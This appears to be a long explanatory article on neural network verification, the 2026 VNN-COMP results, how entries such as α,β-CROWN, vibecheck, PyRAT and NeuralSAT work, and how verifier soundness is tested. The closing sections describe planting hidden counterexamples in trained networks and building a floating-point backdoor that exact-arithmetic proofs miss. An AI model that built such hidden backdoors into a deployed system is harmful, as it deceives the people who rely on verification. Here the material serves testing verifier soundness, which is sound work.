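Wang and colleagues also measured how α and β affect verification time, using the small CIFAR-10 network with 100 properties. The average time was 234 seconds with only α, 174 with only β and 140 with both. Optimising the hidden-layer bounds as well reduced it to 118. *Fast and Complete* had earlier reported speed-ups of up to five times over other verifiers. The developers ran these comparisons themselves, but the competition results support their main conclusion that the combination is strong.

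### Why it suits graphics processors

A backward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly. The cases in branch and bound share the same weights and differ only in their splits and bounds, so a GPU can process many at once. Wang and colleagues processed up to 4,096 cases together. Linear programming solvers are much harder to run in parallel.

An older verifier that used BaBSR with a linear programming solver processed about one case every two seconds on the small CIFAR-10 network, according to its developers' results. β-CROWN processed more than 2,000 per second with the same splitting rule. The older verifier timed out on 36 of the 100 properties, and β-CROWN on six.

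Computing loose bounds quickly on many cases can also certify more images than computing tight bounds slowly on a few. SDP-FO, which uses a tighter relaxation, needed two to three hours per property and certified 43.4% of the images for the MNIST network in the table. β-CROWN certified 70.5%, taking an average of 21 seconds per image.

The hardware explains only part of this success. On a single CPU core, β-CROWN took an average of 249 seconds on the small CIFAR-10 network, about twice as long as on a GPU. The GPU processed 26 times as many cases but solved only one more of the 100 properties. Each extra level of splitting can double the number of cases, so processing 26 times as many covers fewer than five more levels.

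### Where it breaks

This doubling is the method's basic weakness. With a thousand unstable ReLUs, a single split often improves the bound only slightly, and the verifier may run out of time after millions of cases without proving much of the problem. A larger ε makes this worse by making more ReLUs unstable and moving the lines further from those that were already unstable. Training can reduce the number of unstable ReLUs, but most networks are not trained with verification in mind.

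Deeper networks are harder to verify because loose bounds in one layer lead to looser lines in the next, as with h3 above. Wang and colleagues tested digit classifiers with five and eight layers and compared the share of images that withstood the attack with the share that the verifier certified. From five layers to eight, the gap between the two grew from 14.3 to 20.0 percentage points with 100 neurons per layer, and from 12.7 to 17.6 with 200. Recomputing all hidden-layer bounds after every split would reduce this looseness, but Wang and colleagues found that it took too much computation and usually computed the bounds only once, at the start.

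Transformers are harder still, because their attention layers multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input. Suppose two such values, p and q, each lie between −1 and 1. Their product is 1 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so any linear upper bound must be at least 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0). The product there is 0, so the bound is too high by at least 1, the product's maximum. On the competition's vision transformers, which have at most 76,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN with clipping proved 61% of the instances, up from 59% without it, and took half as long. The attack had already failed on all of these instances, so the remaining 39% are undecided.

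Large networks can also exhaust a GPU's memory. The second layer of VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition, has 3.2 million neurons. Storing a linear formula in all 150,528 inputs for each neuron would take 1.9 terabytes, and the GPU that most teams used in 2026 has 24 gigabytes. Each of these neurons depends on only 75 inputs, a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in three colours, so storing only those terms takes about 1 gigabyte. But the patches grow with depth, and by the tenth layer the formulas would need about 41 gigabytes.

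A verifier can process such a layer in pieces or skip the stable neurons, but this takes more time or extra bookkeeping. It also has less memory for working on many cases at once. On a GPU with 24 gigabytes, Wang and colleagues used batches of 4,096 cases for some small CIFAR-10 networks but only 8 for a deeper one. Batches that small lose much of the advantage of using a GPU.

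## How the other entries work and where they have placed

α,β-CROWN has won every ranked edition of VNN-COMP, but the tools just behind it have changed.

| Edition | Winner | Others in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | α,β-CROWN | VeriNet; ERAN and OVAL (tied for third) |
| 2022 | α,β-CROWN | MN-BaB, VeriNet |
| 2023 | α,β-CROWN | Marabou, PyRAT |
| 2024 | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT, PyRAT |
| 2025 | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT, PyRAT |
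| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck, PyRAT |

The change is partly due to the absence of VeriNet, ERAN, OVAL, MN-BaB and Marabou, which all reached the top three at some point but did not compete in 2026. The next table ranks all the 2026 entries in the regular track, where the maximum score was 2,400, and lists the credited answers that Ladner and colleagues report.

| Place | Tool | Developers | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
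|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and others | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | vibecheck | Stony Brook University | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | CEA-List, a French research institute | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | Vanderbilt University | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | Technical University of Munich | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |
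| 7 | Bright | University of Kent | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| 8 | n2v | Vanderbilt University | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen University | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |
| 10 | ACT | University of New South Wales | 650.3 | 799 | 759 |
| 11 | nnenum | Stony Brook University | 489.3 | 683 | 695 |
| 12 | SobolBox | IIT Gandhinagar | 450.8 | 204 | 355 |
| 13 | Agate | David Shriver | 0 | 254 | 0 |

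The extended track had the same top three, with 600, 574 and 478 points out of 600. NeuralSAT did not enter it.

### NeuralSAT: learning from failed cases

NeuralSAT bases its search on SAT solvers, programs that look for true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, a SAT solver identifies the choices that caused it and records a rule, called a clause, that forbids that combination. NeuralSAT applies this method to ReLUs, using one true-or-false variable per ReLU to represent whether it is active or inactive. It uses bounds on the network to check whether a counterexample is still possible under a partial set of choices.

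Take the two-ReLU network from the first section, y = h1 + h2, and the true property y ≤ 2.5:

1. With h1 inactive, y is at most 2, so this case contains no counterexample. The clause is "h1 is active".
2. With h1 active and h2 inactive, y is again at most 2. The clause is "h1 is inactive or h2 is active".
3. The first clause now forces h1 to be active, and the second then forces h2 to be active. In that case y = 2·x1, which is at most 2, so no case remains and the property is proved.

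This takes the same work as ordinary branch and bound because the network is so small, but clauses save time in larger networks. If the verifier has fixed ten ReLUs when it rules out a case, but only two of those choices mattered, the clause includes only those two. The verifier can then rule out any later case with the same two choices without computing new bounds. α,β-CROWN's BICCOS cuts use the same information to tighten the bounds.

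NeuralSAT solved all 100 instances of SAT ReLU, the benchmark built from logic puzzles, where clause learning might be expected to help most. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and Bright also solved all 100. On image classifiers, NeuralSAT was clearly better than PyRAT, solving 136 of 200 TinyImageNet instances against PyRAT's 110, though α,β-CROWN solved 177. NeuralSAT proved only 63 of 200 instances on the vision transformers, perhaps partly because clauses about active and inactive ReLUs can't directly help with the multiplications in a transformer's attention layers.

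NeuralSAT lost more points to wrong answers than to any weakness in its search. Besides the 86 wrong answers on safeNLP, it gave 8 on SoundnessBench, where it scored 0. Without those 8, its 27 right answers there would have earned 50.9 points.

### PyRAT and CORA: zonotopes

CROWN works backwards from the output. PyRAT and CORA instead pass a set of values forward through the network, layer by layer. The set is a *zonotope*, in which every value is a constant plus multiples of shared terms e1, e2 and so on, each between −1 and 1.

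In the two-ReLU network, the inputs are x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. The sum z = x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2, and over that range ReLU(z) lies between the parallel lines z/2 and z/2 + 1. A new term, e3, describes the position between the two lines. The second ReLU needs another, e4:

h1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e3
h2 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e4
y = 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4

The last formula is at most 3, the same bound that CROWN gives. For the difference h1 − h2, the terms add up to e2 + 0.5·e3 − 0.5·e4, which is at most 2. That bound is exact, and CROWN reached it only after adjusting the slope of a line. But the parallel lines give a worse lower bound on y, which is never negative. Their formula allows values down to −1, while CROWN can prove y ≥ 0 by choosing a flat lower line for each ReLU.

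The shared terms also connect the output to the inputs. In the formula for y, the terms e3 and e4 can add at most 1, so y can exceed 2.5 only if e1 is above 0.5. CORA uses this kind of reasoning to shrink the set of inputs that might be unsafe, then repeats the analysis on the smaller set. The method resembles Clip-and-Verify in α,β-CROWN, and in this example it leaves the same part of the square, where x1 is between 0.5 and 1.

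Another use is comparing two runs of a network. Suppose one run gives 3 + e1 and the other gives 2.9 + e1. The first output is always 0.1 larger, even though their ranges, 2 to 4 and 1.9 to 3.9, overlap almost completely. PyRAT's developers say such relations help it handle the new VNN-LIB 2.0 properties. On the benchmark with pairs of ACAS Xu networks, PyRAT proved 40 of the 50 properties, more than vibecheck (34) or CORA (28) but fewer than α,β-CROWN (46).

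Zonotopes require a lot of computation in large networks because each unstable ReLU adds a term. With 3,072 inputs and 10,000 unstable ReLUs, the formula for a single value can have 13,072 terms. Both tools use a GPU to speed up the calculations, and both split the problem into cases when the first bound is too loose. PyRAT splits the inputs on small problems and the ReLUs on larger ones.

The results fit this description. PyRAT solved every instance of ACAS Xu, linearizenn and TLLVerifyBench, whose networks have at most five inputs, but only 119 of 200 on CIFAR-100 and 70 of 200 on the vision transformers. CORA solved 184 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances. It also entered CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet but solved no instances of either.

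Verifiers can still fail on networks with few inputs. The drone-control benchmark LSNC-ReLU has only six inputs and a network with 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck each proved 68 of its properties, and PyRAT proved none. The time limit averages 27 seconds, and even α,β-CROWN needed millions of cases on an earlier set of these problems, so a verifier with looser bounds or slower splitting is unlikely to finish in time.

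CORA also has trouble finding counterexamples in some networks. On the benchmark about the lifetime of aircraft parts, it proved all 45 true properties but found none of the 17 violations, scoring 72.6. It had the same problem on MetaRoom, where it completed 90 proofs but found no counterexamples.

### nnenum and NNV: star sets

A zonotope is always symmetrical about its centre, so it can't represent, for example, the triangular half of the input square where x1 + x2 ≤ 0. A *star set* can represent this triangle because it consists of variables that satisfy a list of linear constraints, together with linear formulas that compute the network's values from those variables.

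This allows an exact analysis. At the first ReLU of the example, the verifier cuts the square along x1 + x2 = 0 into two triangles, and the second ReLU cuts each triangle in two. In each of the four pieces, y is a linear formula, and a linear programming solver finds its maximum. The maxima are 2, 2, 2 and 0, as in the table in the first section. For the false property y ≤ 1.5, the method gives all the counterexamples instead of just one. For instance, in the piece where both ReLUs are active, the counterexamples are the points with x1 above 0.75. NNV can construct and display such sets.

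The number of pieces can double with every unstable ReLU, so both tools try faster methods first. nnenum starts with approximations that enclose the true set and splits only when these fail. NNV runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs to look for a counterexample, then tries one or two approximate star-set methods, and finally the exact one.

nnenum shows both the strength and the weakness of this approach on ACAS Xu. It proved all 139 true properties in 2026. On the first instance it needed 0.99 seconds, less than half of α,β-CROWN's 2.37. On another it needed 61.5 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 2.26 and PyRAT 1.83. Simple linear programming solvers on a processor are quick when a few pieces are enough, but the time rises steeply when there are many.

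On larger networks, nnenum does poorly, partly because it finds few counterexamples. On the CORA team's benchmark, it proved 21 properties, close to the best result of 25, but it found only one counterexample while the best verifiers found 127, so it scored 14.5. On NN4Sys, it proved 22 of 194 properties.

NNV's search for counterexamples is also weak. In 2026, the same Vanderbilt group first entered n2v, a Python rewrite of NNV that also uses star sets but searches for counterexamples with projected gradient descent. n2v found 32 counterexamples on CIFAR-100 and 35 on TinyImageNet, compared with 12 and 10 for NNV. It still finished behind NNV because it proved nothing on either benchmark, while NNV reported 93 and 80 proofs.

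### SobolBox and conformal prediction: answers from samples

SobolBox uses only the network's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. It runs the network on many inputs from a Sobol sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random sampling. On the interval from 0 to 1, for example, such a sequence can begin with 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4. Starting from the most promising points, SobolBox then uses general optimisation methods to search for the largest and smallest outputs.

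If one of these inputs breaks the property, SobolBox has a counterexample. If the whole range of outputs it has found satisfies the property, it answers "unsat". For y ≤ 2.5 in the two-ReLU network, it would find a maximum close to 2 and report the property as proved. The answer is right, but the search hasn't ruled out higher values at inputs it didn't try. This is why its developer, Sarthak Das, calls these answers unsound.

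Such a search for counterexamples works best when the network has few inputs. Suppose the counterexamples fill a region a thousandth as wide as the allowed range in each direction. About one random point in a million falls inside that region with two inputs, and about one in 10¹⁵ with five. Optimisation helps only if the outputs around the region indicate which way to move.

SobolBox received full points on TLLVerifyBench (two inputs) and linearizenn (four inputs), and 84.4 on ACAS Xu (five inputs). On safeNLP, which has 30 inputs, it found only 203 of the 662 known violations. Its running time hardly depends on how hard the problem is. It took 65 to 69 seconds on each of the first ACAS Xu instances, including those that nnenum solved in about one second.

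NNV also has a statistical method, *conformal prediction*, which it can use on networks too large for star sets. Unlike SobolBox's "unsat", its result comes with a probabilistic guarantee. In a simple version, the verifier runs the network on 999 random inputs and records the largest output, then draws one more input in the same way. Each of the 1,000 outputs is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the new one exceeds all the others is one in 1,000, or less if there can be ties. This holds for a network of any size because the reasoning depends only on the number of outputs, not on the network's weights.

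In the two-ReLU network, the largest of 999 random outputs would typically be about 1.997. Averaged over all such experiments, a new random input has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a larger output than the largest one sampled. This doesn't mean that y never exceeds 1.997, since y = 2 at (1, 0). Taking more samples brings the largest output closer to 2 but never proves an upper bound.

The difference matters most for adversarial examples, because an attacker searches for a bad input instead of drawing inputs at random. VNN-COMP still scores such an answer like any other proof. NNV's doubtful CIFAR-100 proofs in 2025 probably came from this method. NNV's 2026 results show a similar pattern. It proved 93 properties of CIFAR-100 networks with millions of parameters, but none on the CORA team's benchmark, which has smaller networks and on which nnenum proved 21 using star sets. That would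 be surprising if all 93 of NNV's proofs came from star sets.

### vibecheck: a verifier written by an AI model

vibecheck finished second in its first competition, and its developers created it with an AI programming agent. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They describe the tool as "vibe-coded", a term for software whose developers tell an AI model what they want and leave the writing of the code largely to the model. Bak published an account of the project in July 2026, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*.

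vibecheck combines most of the methods covered so far. It has bound propagation with adjustable slopes in the style of α-CROWN, zonotopes, star sets and a mixed-integer solver. For splitting, it has a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a GPU, which the developers call "maybe new". They evidently had not settled whether the solver contains a new idea or is a variant of a published one.

The two developers also belong to the team behind nnenum, so one can compare vibecheck with a verifier that Bak had worked on for years. On the 12 regular benchmarks where nnenum appears in the results, nnenum scored 489.3 points and vibecheck scored 1,193.5. This comparison does not isolate the effect of AI programming, because nnenum uses no GPU and has an older design. Still, the group went from eleventh place to second without first spending several years building a GPU-based verifier by hand, as the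 α,β-CROWN team had done.

vibecheck and α,β-CROWN got the same score on 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. vibecheck was ahead on two and behind on nine, and most of its deficit of 65.4 points came from a few of these:

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN: right answers | vibecheck: right answers | vibecheck's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 36 of 45 | 22 of 45 | −38.9 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 38 of 60 | 33 of 60 | −13.2 |
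| VGGNet16 | 18 of 18 | 16 of 18 | −11.1 |
| ViT | 123 of 200 | 111 of 200 | −6.0 |
| NN4Sys | 194 of 194 | 184 of 194 | −5.2 |
| SoundnessBench | 59 of 60, one wrong | 53 of 60 | +17.0 |

The traffic-sign networks are unusual because they reduce many values to +1 or −1. The function that does this is flat except for a jump at 0, so gradient-based attacks usually get stuck. No verifier proved any of these properties, so the entire difference comes from 14 counterexamples. PyRAT found only one counterexample there, and the other tools do not appear in the results.

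The SoundnessBench scores, on the other hand, make vibecheck look better than it was. α,β-CROWN gave more correct answers but lost 150 points for a wrong one. Without that error, its lead would have been about 93 points.

Bak's role as an organiser does not seem to have helped vibecheck's scores. Bak proposed or co-proposed the cGAN, linearizenn and VGGNet16 benchmarks. On these, vibecheck scored 100 on the first two and 88.9 on VGGNet16, while α,β-CROWN scored 100 on all three. The other general chair of VNN-COMP, Taylor Johnson, also has an entry, as a member of the team behind NNV and n2v.

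The competition suits this way of writing software. The networks are public, anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, and results from earlier years show which answers to expect on many instances, so an AI agent can quickly see whether a change helps. It could probably also draw on the published papers and open code of earlier verifiers. A team with a new kind of network and no earlier results would have less to test its code against, especially for proofs.

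### Method, coverage, hardware and tuning

A tool's ranking partly reflects its method. Ladner and colleagues observe that the best tools again combined linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. But tools that share this method still differ a lot. The clearest example is Bright, which Max Peeperkorn and Elena Botoeva built on the published techniques behind α-CROWN and β-CROWN. They do not list the cutting planes that the α,β-CROWN team added later.

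| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck | NeuralSAT | Bright | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| SAT ReLU | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| MetaRoom | 100 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 98 |
| Relusplitter | 120 | 120 | 120 | 108 | 82 | 94 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 137 | 122 | 119 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 177 | 178 | 136 | 140 | 110 |

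Bright matches the winner on the first three benchmarks but solves about a quarter fewer instances on the two sets of image classifiers. That gap probably comes partly from the later additions and partly from better settings or faster code, but the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

Bright placed seventh largely because it supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs, and appears in the results of only 11 regular benchmarks. It scored 1,000.5 points on those 11, slightly more than PyRAT's 995.4. PyRAT finished third because it scored another 818 points on the other 13.

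Hardware affected the ranking less than one might expect. Ten tools ran on the same type of machine with a GPU, and their scores ranged from 0 to 2,344. The three tools that ran without a GPU finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth, and one of them, the deliberately simple SuperSimple, beat ACT and Agate. NNV finished fifth although only its conformal method uses the GPU.

According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of cases at once on a GPU when it splits the inputs. But in Wang and colleagues' test on a small image classifier, running on a GPU settled only one more property than running on a single processor core.

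The effect of tuning is harder to measure because the competition never runs both tuned and untuned versions of the same verifier. But a tool can do well without tuning. NeuralSAT, which its developers do not tune, came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, says one reason for entering SuperSimple was that the best verifiers are complex to configure, whereas SuperSimple needs far less expertise. *Automated Algorithm Configuration of α,β-CROWN* (2026), by Kaulen and Holger Hoos, addresses this problem directly. In automated configuration, a program tries many combinations of settings on practice instances and keeps those that work best. Testing these settings on other instances then shows whether the gain carries over. If the organisers gave every entry the same amount of automated configuration, the ranking would depend less on how well each team knows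 the benchmarks.

*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) compared local robustness verifiers on 79 networks. No verifier was best on all of them. Different tools solved different instances, so a portfolio of several tools could do better than any single one.

The 2026 competition leaves less room for such gains. α,β-CROWN solved every instance on 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and 3,164 of 3,373 instances in total. A second verifier could add correct answers on at most the remaining 209, including 77 in ViT and 40 in CIFAR-100. ACT reported all 200 ViT properties as proved, but no other verifier proved more than 123, and ACT proved only 35 on CIFAR-100. ACT's ViT result lowered every other verifier's score on that benchmark without changing the order of the top four.

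König and colleagues tested the tools as a practitioner might use them, while the teams in the competition had weeks to adapt theirs to known networks. A user with a new network may therefore still gain from trying a second verifier. The second verifier may also be faster, and running time no longer affects the competition scores. On the first 45 ACAS Xu instances, for example, PyRAT was usually a little faster than α,β-CROWN, although both took only a few seconds.

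## Whether a verifier's "proved" can be trusted

The organisers can check a counterexample, but a "proved" answer comes with nothing they could check, so they accept it unless another verifier refutes it. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed when counterexamples are hard to find, which is also when testing can't replace a proof.

In 2023 a verifier called Marabou reported every property in ViT, the benchmark of vision transformers, as proved, and no other entry found a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *SoundnessBench* that the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. ACT's 200 proofs on the same benchmark in 2026 also went unrefuted. They may be right, but the competition was unlikely to reveal any that were wrong, because the benchmark's proposers had removed the images on which an attack succeeded. The proposers themselves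 warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, as Ladner and colleagues record.

Two other benchmarks get around this problem because their designers know at least some of the right answers in advance.

### SAT ReLU: formulas turned into networks

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built SAT ReLU to test verifiers for bugs. Each of its 100 networks encodes a random logical formula with 2 to 100 variables, and half of the formulas have a solution. A network for v variables and c clauses has v inputs between 0 and 1, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 if the inputs solve the formula, and the second is positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1.

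The following network has this structure. To keep the example short, its formula, "(a or b) and (not a or not b)", has only two variables, and each clause has two terms instead of three.

h1 = ReLU(1 − a − b)
h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1)
y1 = 1 − h1 − h2
y2 = ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(2b − 1)

Each of the first two ReLUs outputs 1 if its clause is false and 0 if it is true. A counterexample must have y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0.

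| Input (a, b) | y1 | y2 | Counterexample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | Yes, it solves the formula |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | No, the second clause is false |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | No, the inputs are not 0 or 1 |

Adding the clauses "(a or not b)" and "(not a or b)" makes the formula unsolvable. These clauses add ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b) to the hidden layer. y1 then reaches 1 only at (0.5, 0.5), which y2 rules out, so the right answer is "unsat".

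Rounding can't explain a false proof here, because the solutions consist of 0s and 1s, which the network processes without rounding error. Unsolvable formulas are also unambiguous, because if every input is within 0.001 of 0 or 1, a false clause with three terms keeps y1 at or below 0.003, far below 1.

Four verifiers solved all 100 instances in 2026. CORA made one error, and SuperSimple made 14. A perfect result shows that a verifier handles many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs correctly, but it is not evidence that its code for convolution, pooling or attention layers is correct, because these networks have no such layers.

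### SoundnessBench: planted counterexamples

Xingjian Zhou and colleagues wanted to test verifiers on more types of network. They trained classifiers to give a wrong answer at chosen points that attacks would miss. A verifier that fails to find such a point has to attempt a proof, and if it reports success, it has a bug.

They trained 26 small networks of nine types. For each network, they generated 20 random inputs with 10, 25 or 75 coordinates and gave each input one of two labels at random. The property to verify was local robustness with ε = 0.2 or 0.5. For half of the inputs, they planted a counterexample by moving every coordinate up or down by 98 to 100% of ε. This puts the counterexample close to a corner of the allowed box, and a box with 25 coordinates has about 34 million corners.

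The training then had two conflicting goals:

1. At each planted point, the wrong class should score higher than the right one, but only by about 0.01. A larger margin would make the point easier for an attack to find.
2. Everywhere else around the 20 inputs, the network should answer correctly. In each round of training, a PGD attack looked for new misclassified points, and the network learned to classify them correctly.

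Correcting one point often undid the correction of another, so training continued on the points from the last 300 rounds. In a comparison on one type of network, training only on the newest points produced no hidden counterexamples, while a window of 300 rounds produced averages of between 5.8 and 10 out of 10.

Finally, the researchers attacked the finished networks with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 PGD steps each, and with a second suite of attacks. These attacks failed to find 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples, which occupy tiny regions. In one network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, the nearest correctly classified point was on average 0.00026 away from the counterexample. A cube extending that far in each direction would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the allowed box's volume.

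Three of the verifiers reported false proofs. The table gives the number for each type of network. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT have two figures, the first for splitting neurons and the second for splitting inputs.

| Type of network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou (2023 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With average pooling | 20 | 10 / 7 | 10 / 4 | 0 |
| With tanh | 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
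| Vision transformers | 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 19 |
| All others | 148 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, but neither could process the vision transformers. Marabou's developers suspected a fault in how the tool worked with the commercial solver Gurobi, but the exact cause remained unknown.

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library they use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window over its inputs and outputs the average at each position. The library's code treated the window as always moving by its own width, so that positions never overlap. Suppose the inputs are 0, b, c and 0, with b and c between 0 and 1, and the window has width two. Moving it two places at a time produces b/2 and c/2, which are at most 0.5. Moving it one place at a time also produces (b + c)/2, which can be 1.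 For a layer whose window moves one place at a time, a verifier with this bug could therefore "prove" that no output exceeds 0.6.

The developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. The bug also shows why agreement between verifiers can be weak evidence. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which came first and second in 2025, both use auto_LiRPA, so anyone who used one to confirm the other's proof could have run the same faulty code twice. SuperSimple, which entered in 2026, also uses auto_LiRPA.

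A verifier can pass SoundnessBench and still have bugs. To measure how large a bug must be before the benchmark detects it, the researchers deliberately added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran them on four of the networks. When they shrank the input range and the hidden-layer bounds, no false proof appeared until the reduction reached 26 to 50%. When they made the verifiers skip random cases during branch and bound, none appeared until the verifiers skipped 38 to 45% of the cases.

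### SoundnessBench in the competition

The α,β-CROWN team proposed a version of SoundnessBench for VNN-COMP. In 2025 it had 50 instances, and α,β-CROWN received credit for a counterexample to every one. NeuralSAT still reported 12 of these properties as proved, and CORA reported 18.

Whether these proofs counted as wrong depended on how strictly counterexamples were checked. In the strict ranking that Kaulen and colleagues used for the official places, NeuralSAT scored 84.0 on the benchmark and CORA 36.0. With the tolerance of 10⁻⁶, all 30 proofs counted as wrong and both verifiers scored 0. If the team trained these networks as in the original study, the planted counterexamples violate the properties by around 0.01, which is 10,000 times the tolerance. In that case, the proofs were false and earned points in the strict ranking only because the submitted counterexamples narrowly failed the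 check. The organisers could have found out whether the proofs were false by running the planted counterexamples themselves.

The 2026 edition had 60 instances, and this time some of the properties were true.

| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 100 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 83.0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39.6 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 26.4 |
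| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 26.4 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

Five verifiers each proved exactly 14 properties, which suggests that these 14 are the true ones. CORA did much better than in 2025, since it proved all 14 and gave no verdict on the rest.

SoundnessBench is a weaker test of the two leading verifiers. A verifier stops once it finds a planted counterexample, so that instance doesn't test whether its proofs are sound. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, so the benchmark could not have exposed any false proofs from that verifier. Zhou and colleagues foresaw this problem and recommend retraining the networks whenever a verifier gains a stronger attack.

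### What the wrong answers of 2026 were

Ladner and colleagues count 955 wrong answers for Agate, most of them probably due to its bug in writing counterexamples. They count 180 for all other entries combined: 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox, and 1 each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. The total includes both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples.

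The benchmark tables can be used to tell some of these errors apart. On most benchmarks, at least one verifier settled every instance, which shows how many properties are true and how many are false. After a verifier's credited answers are subtracted from these totals, its errors must be among the properties that remain. An error on a true property can only be a false alarm, while an error on a false one is either a false proof or a violation reported with an invalid counterexample.

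| Verifier and benchmark | Wrong answers | True properties without credit | False properties without credit | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT, safeNLP | 86 | 28 | 89 | At least 58 on false properties |
| nnenum, safeNLP | 54 | 156 | 83 | Undecided |
| SuperSimple, SAT ReLU | 14 | 19 | 16 | Undecided |
| ACT, distribution shifts | 7 | 0 | 7 | All on false properties |
| ACT, ACAS Xu | 3 | 7 | 1 | At least 2 false alarms |
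| CORA, SAT ReLU | 1 | 0 | 1 | On a false property |

If the 14 proofs are right, at least seven of NeuralSAT's eight errors on SoundnessBench concern false properties. Those errors could well be false proofs, since the same version of NeuralSAT probably produced 12 false proofs on this benchmark a year earlier. On safeNLP, invalid counterexamples remain the more likely explanation. α,β-CROWN's single error could be either a false proof or an invalid counterexample.

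SobolBox's two errors, both on the image-generation benchmark cGAN, were most likely false proofs. The properties were false in both cases, and SobolBox bases its "unsat" answers on the range of outputs it has found, which can miss a violation. It also received credit for nine cGAN proofs, while no other verifier got more than eight. The extra proof may be just as unreliable, but nobody found a counterexample.

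The organisers have published each verifier's result files, so a full breakdown should be possible. It would be more useful than the current total because it would show the number of false proofs, which is the closest thing the competition has to a measure of soundness.

### Finding bugs without a counterexample

A verifier can compute a wrong bound and still give the right answer. Suppose a bug makes it compute a range of −1 to 1 for x1 + x2 in the two-ReLU network from the first section, when the true range is −2 to 2. The verifier would report y ≤ 2.5 as proved. Since the property is true, comparing its answer with those of other verifiers would not reveal the bug.

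Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui describe ACT's check for such cases in a 2026 paper on detecting unsoundness in verifiers. According to Ladner and colleagues, the check compares values from sample runs of the network with the bounds the verifier computed. If any value falls outside its bounds, the verifier has a bug. In the example, a quarter of all allowed inputs give a sum below −1 or above 1, so 20 random samples would have a 99.7% chance of exposing the bug.

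The check needs no second verifier and no false property, and it points to the layer where the error occurs. It is weaker in large networks, where correct bounds are often so loose that a badly wrong bound could still contain every sampled value. ACT's own ten errors show that the check does not catch everything.

Once a developer has a case that triggers a bug, another program can help locate the cause. Zhou and colleagues mention DelBugV, which shrinks the network step by step for as long as the bug persists.

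### Proofs in exact arithmetic, networks in rounded arithmetic

Even a verifier without bugs usually proves a statement about a network that computes with exact numbers, while a deployed network rounds after almost every operation. The difference between their outputs is normally tiny, but someone can deliberately design a network that makes it large.

With 32-bit numbers, 1,000,000,000 + 1 gives 1,000,000,000, because the next larger number that the format can store is 1,000,000,064. Add the following neurons to the two-ReLU network, with the constant 1 coming from an earlier neuron:

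p = 1 + 1,000,000,000
r = p − 1,000,000,000
u = ReLU(1 − r)
z = h1 + h2 + 10 · ReLU(x1 + u − 1.9)

In exact arithmetic, r is 1 and u is 0. The last ReLU is then always inactive, z equals the old output y, and "z ≤ 2.5" is true. With 32-bit numbers, r is 0 and u is 1. The network behaves as before while x1 is at most 0.9, but at (1, 0) it outputs 3, a backdoor that a proof in exact arithmetic cannot reveal.

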